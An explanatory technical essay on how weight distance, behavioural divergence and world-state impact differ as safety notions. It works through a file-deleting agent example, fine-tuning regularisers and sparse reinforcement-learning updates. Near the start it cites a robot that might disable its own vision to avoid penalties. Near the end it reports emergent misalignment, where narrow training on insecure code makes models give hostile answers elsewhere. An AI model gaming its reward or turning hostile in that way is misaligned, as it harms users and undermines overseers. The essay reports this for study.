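# Closeness in Parameters, in Behaviour and in World State as Distinct Safety Notions

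## Three things a safety method can hold close: weights, behaviour and the world

Developers of AI systems usually take a model they have already run and tested and train it further for a new purpose. Many safety methods aim to keep the result close to something the developers already trust, but they differ in what they keep close. Some limit how far training moves the model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Others limit how far training moves the model's behaviour, meaning the probability that it produces each output or action. Methods from a separate line of research, mostly on agents that act in an environment, limit how far an agent's actions move the world from a starting or default condition. Researchers use terms like "distance" and "staying near" for all three, so a reader can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

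People want closeness for two main reasons. First, they have evidence about the existing system, and tests of the old model bear on the new one only as far as the new one resembles it. Second, the new training objective may be wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. It will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the objective omits the vase. The paper also describes a robot that earns reward when it sees no mess and might therefore disable its own vision.

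Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect the worry about objectives to closeness. Designers train on a proxy reward that only approximates what they want, chosen because it tracks the real goal under some familiar pattern of behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. When the researchers optimised speed without restraint, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the human-like policy. Staying close to familiar driving keeps the system where speed is still a useful proxy for short commutes.

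A related argument applies to the world. People have already arranged much of it to suit themselves, so Amodei and colleagues expect unplanned changes to be bad on average. Both arguments depend on the quality of the reference, because a system that stays close to a flawed model keeps its flaws.

### From weights to world state

A model's weights, θ, determine its policy, π, once the surrounding software and sampling settings are fixed. The policy gives the probability of each output or action in each situation. As the policy acts and the environment responds, they produce a sequence of situations and actions called a trajectory, τ. The trajectory results in a world state, which is the condition of everything outside the model, such as files, accounts, objects and the options open to people.

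Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard formula for the probability of a trajectory of T steps:

p_π(τ) = ρ₀(s₀) × ∏ π(a_t | s_t) · p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), with the product running over t = 0, …, T−1

Here ρ₀(s₀) is the probability of the starting situation. Each step contributes two factors, the probability that the policy takes action a_t in situation s_t and the probability that the environment moves to s_{t+1} as a result. In Lambert's thermostat example, the policy turns the heater on or off, while the physics of the room determines how fast the temperature rises. Training changes only the policy's factors, π, but the environment's factors largely determine how much a given change in the policy matters.

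The environment plays a small role for a chatbot. Lambert notes that in the usual training set-up, an episode is one prompt and the model's reply, and the reply does not affect the next prompt. But when an agent edits files or moves money, each action changes what it finds at the next step and what remains when it stops.

The worked example throughout is an agent that cleans up a disk by making 1,000 independent choices. At each one it either archives a file, which anyone can reverse, or deletes the file permanently. The original model, with weights θ₀ and policy π₀, deletes with probability 0.0001 at each choice. Its developers then retrain it, perhaps to free up space faster, and the retrained model, with weights θ and policy π, deletes with probability 0.001. The relevant world state is which files are in the archive and which no longer exist. A real agent's probabilities would vary with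 file names and contents, but fixed probabilities keep the arithmetic simple.

### The four parts of a closeness claim

The statement "the retrained model is close to the original" has no definite meaning until the speaker says what is being compared, what it is compared with, how distance is measured, and which inputs or time period the comparison covers.

Even within one of these notions, a method must specify what it compares. "Behaviour" can mean the probabilities of actions in a given situation, or the distribution of situations and actions that a policy visits over time, called the occupancy measure. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish the two because an occupancy measure also captures where the actions lead. Comparisons of world states likewise depend on how the state is described. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which can be described as a constant part of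 a room or a constantly changing one.

The reference may be fixed or moving. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a widely used training algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy from its predecessor. Hundreds of small updates can still move the policy far from where it began. Comparing it with one saved checkpoint, a copy of the weights from a particular moment, would reveal that drift. For the world, the reference is called a baseline, and it may be the starting state or the state that would have arisen if the agent had done nothing. These two states differ whenever the world changes by itself. An agent penalized for any distance from the starting state has a reason to resist changes that people make.

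The choice of distance matters most for weights, where the obvious measure, Euclidean distance, is the least informative. In *Neural Net Training Dynamics*, Grosse (2022) says this distance "isn't very meaningful" because a network is a complicated nonlinear function of its weights. He suggests comparing the two networks' outputs instead.

A comparison of outputs then needs inputs. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, define the squared distance between two networks f and g as an average over an input distribution:

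‖f − g‖² = E_x [ |f(x) − g(x)|² ]

In experiments with image classifiers, a few hundred examples were generally enough to estimate the distance between two networks' outputs to within a few percent. The estimate applies only to inputs from the same distribution as those examples, so two networks with a small distance may still differ on other inputs.

Averaging can also hide a large local difference. The theory in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), the predecessor of PPO, calls for a limit on the change in the policy at every state. The practical algorithm limits only the average change over the states the old policy visits. The paper reports similar performance from both, which is reassuring for training speed, but the two limits can differ greatly in the safety they provide. Suppose a policy faces 1,000 equally common situations, behaves exactly as before in 999 of them, and switches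 from always archiving to always deleting in the other. The largest change in the probability of deletion is 1, while the average change is 0.001.

For trajectories and world states, the period measured matters in the same way as the choice of inputs. Measuring one choice by the file-cleaning agent is different from measuring a run of 1,000. The disk may also look harmless on the evening of the run, until someone needs a deleted file a month later.

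### Three ways to compare two policies

Take a model that answers a question with "yes" or "no". The reference policy Q gives each answer probability 0.5. The trained policy P gives "yes" probability 0.9 and "no" probability 0.1.

**Likelihood ratio.** This is how many times more probable an output is under one policy than under the other:

r(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

For "yes" the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and for "no" it is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A ratio of 1 would mean the policies give that output the same probability. Each output has its own ratio, so comparing the policies as a whole requires a statement that covers all the ratios, such as that none exceeds 2.

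**Total variation distance.** This is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event, where an event is any set of outcomes. *Refined Pinsker's and reverse Pinsker's inequalities for probability distributions of different dimensions* (2022) states it as a supremum over events A. For a finite list of outcomes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences, the form in *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022):

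TV(P, Q) = sup_A |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ_x |P(x) − Q(x)|

In the example, the total variation distance is ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. When there are only two outcomes, it equals the absolute difference in the probability of either one. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that share no outcomes.

**KL divergence.** This is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, with the outputs drawn from P:

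KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The example gives 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 ≈ 0.368 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the distributions are the same. But it depends on the order of its arguments, and KL(Q‖P) here is about 0.511. For this reason Lambert treats the common phrase "KL distance" as colloquial. With the trained policy first, the divergence is large when that policy often produces outputs that the reference rarely produces, and infinite if the reference never produces them. Putting the reference first makes the divergence large when the trained policy stops producing outputs that were common under the reference.

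The three measures can give very different results for rare outcomes. If the probability of an action rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the likelihood ratio for that action is 1,000. The total variation distance is just under 0.001, and the KL divergence, with the new policy first, is about 0.006 nats. Whether the change counts as small depends on whether one cares about typical behaviour or about that action.

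### Penalties and constraints

A training method can use any of these distances in two ways. Write J(π) for the expected reward of a policy and D for the chosen distance from the reference. A penalty trades closeness against reward:

maximise J(π) − β · D(π, π₀)

A constraint sets a fixed limit:

maximise J(π) subject to D(π, π₀) ≤ δ

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of D. If β is 0.1 and D is a KL divergence, a policy 5 nats from the reference loses 0.5 units of reward, so moving there improves the objective whenever it raises reward by more than 0.5. A constraint rules out any policy beyond δ, however high its reward, although practical algorithms often enforce the limit only approximately.

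Schulman and colleagues compare penalties and constraints as ways to limit single policy updates. They explain that the theory behind trust region policy optimization suggests a penalty, but the algorithm uses a constraint because one value of the penalty coefficient β rarely works well across different problems, or even throughout one training run. They also tested a penalty that adjusts β during training. After each update, their procedure measures the KL divergence from the previous policy, halves β if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if it is more than 1.5 times the target. The divergence still occasionally missed the target by a substantial amount.

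Benjamin and colleagues point out that a penalty term can be read as the Lagrangian of a constraint, which means roughly that a given penalty coefficient corresponds to some limit. The developer who picks the coefficient does not know that limit in advance. Knowing that a team trained its model with a KL penalty is therefore not enough to determine how far the model moved, and someone has to measure the distance afterwards.

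### Three questions about the file-cleaning agent

Each kind of closeness is typically encouraged with a penalty. For weights, *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) recommends a squared penalty on their distance from the pre-trained values. For behaviour, according to Lambert, most training from human feedback as of 2026 subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence from a reference policy. For the world, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes impact measures, which subtract from the reward a multiple of the deviation between the actual state and a baseline state.

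The purpose of a task is usually to change something in the world. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption that the agent's objective does not require, such as a robot breaking a vase while carrying boxes, but not a robot breaking eggs to make an omelette. The file-cleaning agent likewise has to change the disk, and its developers would want to know which changes the retraining added.

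They can ask three questions about the retrained version, each of which needs its own reference and its own distance.

| Question | What is compared | Reference | Possible distance | Inputs or period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far did the weights move? | θ | The original checkpoint θ₀ | Squared Euclidean distance | None; nobody has to run the model |
| How far did the choices move? | The probabilities of archiving and deleting | The original policy π₀ | Likelihood ratio, total variation or KL divergence | One choice, or all 1,000 together |
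| How different is the disk afterwards? | The files on it | The disk before the run, or the disk the original model would have left | Number of files gone for good | At the end of the run, or at some later date |

The two deletion probabilities, 0.0001 and 0.001, describe the agent's choices. They don't determine how much the weights changed, because either a small edit or a long retraining run could have produced them. They give the odds of each number of deletions, but the damage to the disk also depends on which files the agent deletes and whether anyone kept a copy.

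## Keeping weights near an earlier checkpoint

The developers of the file-cleaning agent have saved its weights from before the retraining, θ₀, and from after it, θ. The change in the weights is Δ = θ − θ₀. For a large language model, Δ has billions of entries, so any statement about its size has to summarize them, and the common ways of doing so can give completely different results.

### Five measures of weight change

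Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squares of the changes, and it treats every weight alike:

‖Δ‖ = √( Σ_i Δ_i² )

A second measure multiplies each squared change by the weight's Fisher information, F_i, which captures how strongly that weight affects the probabilities of the model's outputs:

√( Σ_i F_i Δ_i² ), where F_i = E[ (∂ ln π(y|x) / ∂θ_i)² ]

E averages over inputs x from some dataset and outputs y drawn from the model. A weight that doesn't affect the outputs for those inputs has zero Fisher information.

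Other measures use the fact that networks keep most of their weights in matrices. If a layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W, adding Δ to W changes the product by Δx. The spectral norm of Δ is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input, max ‖Δx‖/‖x‖. The rank of Δ is the number of independent directions in which Δx can point. Another measure is the number of weights that changed.

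Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and two possible changes to its weights, written row by row:

A = [ 10, 0 ; 0, 0 ]

B = [ 0.01, 0.01 ; 0.01, −0.01 ]

If we treat each output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the Fisher information of a weight is the mean square of the input it multiplies. Suppose the first input is zero throughout the dataset and the second has a mean square of 1. Then the Fisher information is 0 for the left-hand weights and 1 for the right-hand weights.

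| Measure | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 10 | 0.02 |
| Fisher-weighted distance | 0 | 0.014 |
| Spectral norm | 10 | 0.014 |
| Rank | 1 | 2 |
| Number of weights changed | 1 | 4 |

A is 500 times as large as B in Euclidean distance, but it changes fewer weights and has a lower rank. Its Fisher-weighted size is zero only because of the dataset. If the first input is 1 after deployment, A shifts the layer's first output by 10.

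### Penalties toward the starting weights

L2-SP, the squared penalty recommended in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* ("SP" stands for starting point), adds a term to the training loss L:

minimise L(θ) + λ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Suppose moving a single weight by d lowers the loss on the new data by g × d. The loss plus the penalty λd² is then lowest at d = g/(2λ). With λ = 1, a slope g of 0.1 moves the weight by 0.05, and a slope of 1 moves it by 0.5. The same coefficient therefore allows ten times the movement when the loss falls ten times as steeply.

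Elastic weight consolidation uses the Fisher-weighted distance instead:

minimise L(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ₀,i)²

It is meant to let a network learn a new task without losing performance on an old one, so developers estimate F on the old task's data. The more a weight mattered for that task, the larger the penalty for moving it a given distance. A weight with F_i = 0 can move any distance without penalty, so change A above would incur none.

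### Projection onto a ball

A hard limit requires a different procedure. Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020), in *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, let the optimiser take its ordinary step and then check each layer's distance from its pre-trained weights. If the new weights Ŵ lie farther than a chosen radius γ from the starting weights W₀, the algorithm pulls them back along a straight line to the edge of the permitted ball:

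W = W₀ + (Ŵ − W₀) / max(1, ‖Ŵ − W₀‖/γ)

The layer cannot end a step outside the ball, whichever optimiser is used. Each layer can have its own radius. The final layer of a classifier is an exception because developers usually train it from scratch for the new categories, so it has no earlier values to stay near.

The paper tests this rule with Euclidean distance and with the maximum absolute row sum, or MARS, norm. The MARS norm is the largest sum of absolute changes in any row of a matrix. For change B above, it is 0.02.

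Gouk and colleagues explain why a developer can't rely on tuning λ to keep a deep network's weights within a chosen ball. The correspondence between penalty and constraint that Benjamin and colleagues observed holds at a stationary point, where the gradient of loss plus penalty is zero. Practitioners stop training when accuracy levels off, and on a dataset of pet photographs the gradient stayed almost constant in size throughout training, even after accuracy had converged. A trained network can therefore lie outside the ball that its penalty supposedly implies. Consistent with this, the penalty and projection both left the weights closer to their starting values than unrestricted training did on the same dataset, but many layers sat exactly at the limit only under projection.

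Projection also tended to give better accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned ResNet-101, a large image classifier, to recognise aircraft models, it reached 51.8% accuracy with no restriction, 60.2% with L2-SP, 69.6% with projection in Euclidean distance and 72.0% with projection in the MARS norm. But on Caltech, a dataset of everyday object categories, L2-SP scored higher, at 79.9% compared with 78.5% and 79.1% for the two projections.

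The theoretical case for staying close is a bound on the network's expected loss on new examples. With probability at least 1 − δ:

E[loss] ≤ training loss + (4 √(log 2d) · c ρ C / √m) · Σ_j (D_j/B_j) · Π_j 2B_j + 3 √( log(2/δ) / (2m) )

Here m is the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions, c the number of classes and C the largest absolute value of any input. The loss runs from 0 to 1, and ρ limits how steeply it can change. For each layer j, B_j is an upper bound on the MARS norm of its weights before and after training, and D_j is an upper bound on how far they move. Halving every D_j halves the middle term if the B_j stay fixed.

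The product on the right makes the bound very loose. If every B_j is 1, ten layers contribute a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and a hundred layers a factor of about 10³⁰, although the loss can never exceed 1. According to the paper, its bounds, like earlier ones, are too loose to guarantee test performance. The bound also covers only error on the new task, so it would hold equally for a network that had lost every other ability. It supports keeping weights near the checkpoint as a way to improve fine-tuning, but it does not guarantee that the old model's behaviour survives.

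### Freezing, adapters and averaging

Developers often restrict weights without bounding their distance from the earlier checkpoint. Freezing layers, for example, fixes Δ at zero for those layers and so caps the number of weights that can change, but a single unfrozen matrix can still move arbitrarily far.

A low-rank adapter, usually known by the abbreviation LoRA, keeps a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

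W = W₀ + UV

If U has r columns and V has r rows, the change UV has rank at most r. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and r = 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The adapter limits the rank of the change but not its size, though people sometimes take the small number of trainable numbers as a sign of a small change. In the two-by-two example, a rank-1 adapter can produce A, which has an entry of 10, but not B, whose largest entry is 0.01. Multiplying U by 1,000 makes the change 1,000 times larger without changing its rank. An adapter can also alter every entry of the matrix it modifies.

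Weight averaging works after training. WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning, mixes the original weights with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁

The resulting model's distance from the original is exactly α times the fine-tuned model's distance, whether measured in Euclidean distance, spectral norm or any other norm. With α = 0.5, a model that moved 10 units in training ends up 5 units from the original, and one that moved 1,000 ends up 500 away. The method therefore limits the distance only to a fraction of how far training moved the model. Apart from rounding effects, it doesn't alter the rank of the change or the number of changed weights.

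WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) adds a similar step to reinforcement learning. It trains several copies of a model, merges them, moves the merged weights partway back to the common starting point, and begins the next round from there. As with PPO's small updates, the weights can still end up far from the first checkpoint after many rounds.

### Low learning rates and short runs

Teams that use none of these methods may still describe a fine-tuned model as close to the original because they trained it with a low learning rate. In plain gradient descent, each update moves a weight by the learning rate, η, times its gradient, so a very large gradient can produce a large step even when η is small.

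Adam, the optimiser behind most language models, divides a running average of gradients by a measure of their recent size, which does cap the step. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove that without weight decay (a separate term that shrinks weights toward zero) no weight moves farther in one step than

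η √( (1 − β₁) / (1 − β₂) )

where β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the two running averages forget old gradients. With the default settings in PyTorch, a common software library, the cap is 10η. Settings common in language-model training bring it down to about 1.4η, and a typical step is close to η.

That limits each step, but the distance a weight moves over a run also depends on the number of steps and whether they point the same way. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, 10,000 typical steps in one direction move a weight by 0.03. That would be about three times the median weight size of 0.0099 that Miahi and Belilovsky report for Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. If the steps mostly cancel, the same run may barely move the weight.

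Fixing the optimiser, learning rate and number of steps together does set a ceiling, equal to the number of steps times the cap. For this run with PyTorch's defaults, it would be 0.3 per weight, which is thirty times the median and too loose to be much use. In practice, short training does tend to keep weights close. When Gouk and colleagues kept enlarging the permitted radius in small experiments on handwritten digits, their measures of the network's complexity stopped growing, which they suspect was an effect of stopping early. But this tendency depends on the data.

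### The dispute over sparse updates

The number of changed weights became contentious in 2025, after a claim about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after this training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. They conclude that reinforcement learning updates a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model effectively as it was.

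A second experiment supported this. The researchers noted which weights had changed in a full training run, then trained again from the same starting point with all the other weights frozen. For the two algorithms they tried, 94.0% and 90.5% of the final weights matched the full run, and test scores were as good or better. The changes were sparse but not low-rank. In the models they checked, the average rank of the change was above 99% of the maximum, so a low-rank adapter could not have reproduced it.

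All of these models stored their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with their size and is about 0.00006 near 0.01. Rounding therefore usually erases an update of 0.000003, a typical size for one step of reinforcement learning.

To test whether this rounding explained the finding, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in float32, a 32-bit format with far smaller gaps between values. The resulting models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. In their setting, most weights had looked untouched because their changes were too small for bfloat16 to represent.

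Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take a position between the two in *The Path Not Taken*. They object that the original study treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For a weight of 0.0005, that tolerance is more than twice the gap between adjacent bfloat16 values, so a stored weight could change and still be counted as unchanged. Using a test for exact equality, they found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity, as the rounding explanation predicts.

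But Zhu and colleagues think rounding is only part of the explanation, partly because common training software accumulates gradients in float32. They compared five models trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. In a middle layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.43 expected by chance. Something about the starting model seems to concentrate the larger changes in particular places, and rounding then hides the smaller changes elsewhere.

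The number of weights that change depends heavily on the number format. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked a language model with 30 billion weights through five kinds of reinforcement learning. The training software kept a float32 master copy of the weights and rounded it to bfloat16 to run the model. At each update, more than 99% of the master weights changed, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the rounded ones did. In one of these runs, 2.4% of the weights changed when rounded to FP16, another 16-bit format, and 0.07% changed when rounded to an 8-bit format.

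The master copy keeps small updates. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that a weight of 0.01 needs about 13 typical steps in the same direction to move from the middle of one rounding interval into the next, at which point the bfloat16 model changes. Without a master copy, rounding erases small updates permanently. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, a paper on robot-control models, cites work on small language models (2026) in which 77% to 98% of weights stored in bfloat16 never changed during full fine-tuning. The effect is therefore unlikely to be specific to reinforcement learning.

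The evidence that reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged is strong for the rounded values in a bfloat16 file but weak for the underlying training process. Reinforcement learning does appear to change fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, since the difference persists when both use the same number format, but this is at least partly because its updates are smaller. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning generally uses lower learning rates because larger ones make it unstable. A developer who reports that 90% of weights did not change should also give the number format and the two checkpoints compared.

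### Measurement without test inputs, and reversal

Weight change is easy to measure. Anyone with both checkpoints can compute Euclidean distance, spectral norm, rank or the number of changed weights without running the model or choosing any prompts, though Fisher-weighted distance does need data. The comparison covers every weight, including those that matter only in situations nobody thought to test. A limit on distance can also be enforced by projecting the weights back within it after each training step, and few other limits on a neural network can be enforced this reliably. These advantages don't establish how well a given distance predicts changes in behaviour.

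Weight changes are also fully reversible if someone has kept the earlier checkpoint. Reloading θ₀ restores every weight exactly, and with the same surrounding software and sampling settings it also restores the original policy π₀. Removing an adapter that was never merged into the main weights does the same. Further training toward the old behaviour would usually only approximate it.

Reloading θ₀ reverses only the changes to the model. Suppose the developers of the file-cleaning agent notice the higher deletion rate after ten runs of 1,000 choices. By then, the retrained agent will have deleted ten files on average, compared with one for the original. Reloading θ₀ lowers the rate again for the eleventh run but does not recover the deleted files.

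## When similar weights mean similar behaviour

The developers of the file-cleaning agent can compute exactly how far retraining moved its weights, but they want to know how much its choices changed. Two results connect these quantities. One limits how much a network's outputs can change, and the other estimates the KL divergence that a small change in weights produces. Both depend on conditions that are hard to check in a large model.

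### A limit on how far outputs can move

Let f_θ(x) be the scores, called logits, that a network gives its possible outputs before converting them to probabilities. A Lipschitz bound has the form

‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖θ − θ₀‖

The constant L is the maximum rate at which the scores can change as the weights change, for a given set of inputs and a given region of weights, such as a ball around θ₀. The region matters because the layers' effects multiply, so the larger the weights in one layer, the more a change in another layer affects the scores. In general, therefore, no finite L holds for all possible weights of a network with two or more layers.

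Where the bound holds, no score can move by more than ε = L‖θ − θ₀‖. No output can then become more than e^(2ε) times as probable, because in the worst case its own score rises by ε and every other score falls by ε. Keeping ε below 1.15 therefore rules out a tenfold increase. Unlike a limit on average KL divergence, this guarantee covers every input in the set and every output, including rare ones.

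But L can be very large. In a chain of ten layers that each multiply their input by one weight, if all the weights and the input are 1, raising a single weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01. If all the weights are 2 instead, the same change raises the output by 2⁹ × 0.01 = 5.12. The slope rises from 1 to 512 because the other nine weights are multiplied together, and the same kind of product makes the bound from Gouk and colleagues so loose.

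Real networks contain normalisation layers that limit this growth, and their typical slopes are much smaller than the worst case, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case. With L = 512, the weights must stay within a distance of 0.0022 to rule out a tenfold increase in any probability.

### The KL divergence from a small change

For small changes, a second result estimates the divergence itself:

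KL(π_θ₀ ‖ π_θ) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ = ½ Σ_i Σ_j F_ij Δ_i Δ_j

where F_ij = E[ (∂ ln π / ∂θ_i) · (∂ ln π / ∂θ_j) ]

F is the Fisher information matrix, and its diagonal entries are the F_i that elastic weight consolidation uses. The formula has no term proportional to Δ because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the weights are unchanged, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. Doubling a small weight change therefore quadruples the divergence. To this level of approximation, swapping the two policies does not change the divergence.

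The off-diagonal entries describe how pairs of weights act together. Suppose a model's output is a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean θ₁ + θ₂. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the true divergence is 0, but the diagonal entries alone give an estimate of 1. Raising both by 1 produces a divergence of 2, and the diagonal estimate is still 1. For a model with 7 billion weights, the full matrix has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so developers have to simplify it.

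The estimate, like the Fisher-weighted distance, applies only to inputs similar to those in the dataset. It also requires F to stay roughly constant between θ₀ and θ. For rare actions, F can change too much for the estimate to hold even when the divergence is small.

### A weight change of 0.023

Suppose the file-cleaning agent computes the log-odds of deletion, ln(p/(1 − p)), and converts them to the probability p. The original probability of 0.0001 corresponds to log-odds of −9.21 and the retrained probability of 0.001 to −6.91, so retraining has to raise the log-odds by 2.30.

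If one weight in the final layer multiplies an activation of 100, raising that weight by 0.023 is enough. This increase is a little more than twice the median weight size Miahi and Belilovsky report for Qwen2.5-7B. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, it takes about 7,700 typical steps in the same direction.

The Fisher formula underestimates the effect. The Fisher information of this weight is p(1 − p) × 100², or almost exactly 1, so the formula estimates the divergence as half of 0.023², or about 0.00027 nats. The true divergence is 0.00067 nats with the original policy first and 0.0014 with the retrained policy first, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 2.5 or 5. This happens because p(1 − p) grows almost tenfold between the old weights and the new ones.

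A second problem is that Fisher-weighted penalties protect common behaviour well but do little to prevent a rare action from becoming ten times as likely. With λ = 1, the elastic weight consolidation penalty for this change would be the same 0.00027, because a weight that affects only a rare action has little Fisher information. If the agent had originally deleted 10% of files, the penalty for the same change in log-odds would be about 0.24, or 900 times as large.

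### Single weights that matter enormously

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting a single weight can reduce a language model's accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing and raise its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by three orders of magnitude. This is the smallest possible edit when measured by the number of weights changed.

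In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletions at the positions Yu and colleagues had listed. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five models, including from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Its accuracy on four-choice science questions fell much less, from 73.3% to 60.5%, because a badly damaged model can still sometimes rank the right answer first. A developer who checked only that test would have underestimated the damage.

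The researchers also deleted very large weights in five other models, with no measurable effect. High magnitude alone is therefore a poor way to find the weights that matter. Yu and colleagues had traced those weights through the unusually large activations they produce. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples.

Another experiment compared several ways of training a small part of OLMo-1B on the science questions. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 61%.

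| What the researchers trained | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| The 100 largest weights | 25.3% |
| The 4,096 largest weights | 26.3% |
| 4,096 random weights in the layers where most of the largest ones sit | 64.2% |
| A rank-8 adapter on those layers | 68.7% |

Guessing would score about 25%. Training 100 weights thus did far more harm than training thousands of others or a whole adapter, so the number of changed weights does not predict the harm.

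### Spillover from small updates

Large effects don't require unusual weights. Suppose the log-odds of deletion depend on 4,096 activations of size 1 instead of one activation of 100. Each weight then needs to change by only 0.00056, for a total Euclidean distance of 0.036. If a model has 7 billion weights of size 0.01, that distance is about 0.004% of the length of its weight vector. With 100 times as many activations, each weight would need to change by one hundredth as much, and the total distance would be one tenth as large.

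Theorists call training "lazy" when the weights move so little that the outputs respond almost linearly to the change. A wide network can learn entirely new answers this way because many tiny changes add up. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues use this property to prove that fine-tuning on a few examples must sometimes change outputs on other inputs.

Their theorem concerns a model trained by gradient descent on squared error. Let J(x) be the matrix of slopes that describes how the outputs for input x respond to each weight, and let

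K = E[ J(x)ᵀJ(x) ]

be its average over the inputs where the developers want nothing to change. If each output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, K is the Fisher matrix for those inputs, and ½ΔᵀKΔ again approximates the KL divergence.

The argument runs as follows. Write ‖r₀‖ for the total gap between the model's current outputs and the new answers, and σ for the greatest rate at which moving the weights can change the outputs on the training examples. To close the gap, the weights have to move a distance of at least ‖r₀‖/(2σ). Gradient descent moves them almost entirely along directions set by the slopes for the training examples. Let γ be the smallest root-mean-square change in the other outputs per unit of movement in any of those directions. Then, for some constant c,

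½ E‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖² ≥ c · ( γ‖r₀‖ / σ )²

The left side measures the change on inputs outside the training set. It must be positive whenever γ is positive, no matter how little the weights move.

A simplified version of the file-cleaning agent shows where γ comes from. Suppose its log-odds of deleting a file are a linear function of two features, which are (1, 0) for temporary files and (0.6, 0.8) for family photos. The developers train the agent until its odds of deleting a temporary file are ten times as high, which adds 2.30 to the log-odds. Gradient descent changes only the first weight, by 2.30, so it also adds 0.6 × 2.30 = 1.38 to the log-odds for photos. The probability of deleting a photo rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0004. If photos had features (0, 1), that probability wouldn't change.

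The theorem assumes that the gap is small enough for training to stay lazy and that the slopes change smoothly. The bound weakens as the number of training examples grows, since γ is a minimum over more directions. The change the theorem guarantees need not be harmful. For example, training an agent to delete one kind of temporary file should probably affect how it treats similar ones.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on small models, the largest of which had a single attention layer. Spillover increased with the overlap between the two sets of inputs. Penalising distance from the starting weights substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but large overlap still produced large spillover. In another test, the model's behaviour sometimes changed more on inputs farther from the training examples. They suggest the theorem as a possible explanation for surprising generalisation in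 language models, but acknowledge that this still needs testing.

### Broad misalignment from small adapters

The best-known example of such generalisation is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models to write insecure code. The models then gave some hostile or extreme answers to questions unrelated to code.

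A rank-1 adapter can produce the effect. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code with adapters of different ranks. They asked each version eight open-ended questions, collected 800 answers and had another language model judge them.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned, share of all answers | Misaligned, share of coherent prose answers | Insecure code on coding tasks |
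|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

Broad misalignment fell as the rank rose, but insecure code became somewhat more common. The second column of percentages matters because models trained on code often answer in code, and such answers would lower the overall rate even if the model behaved no better.

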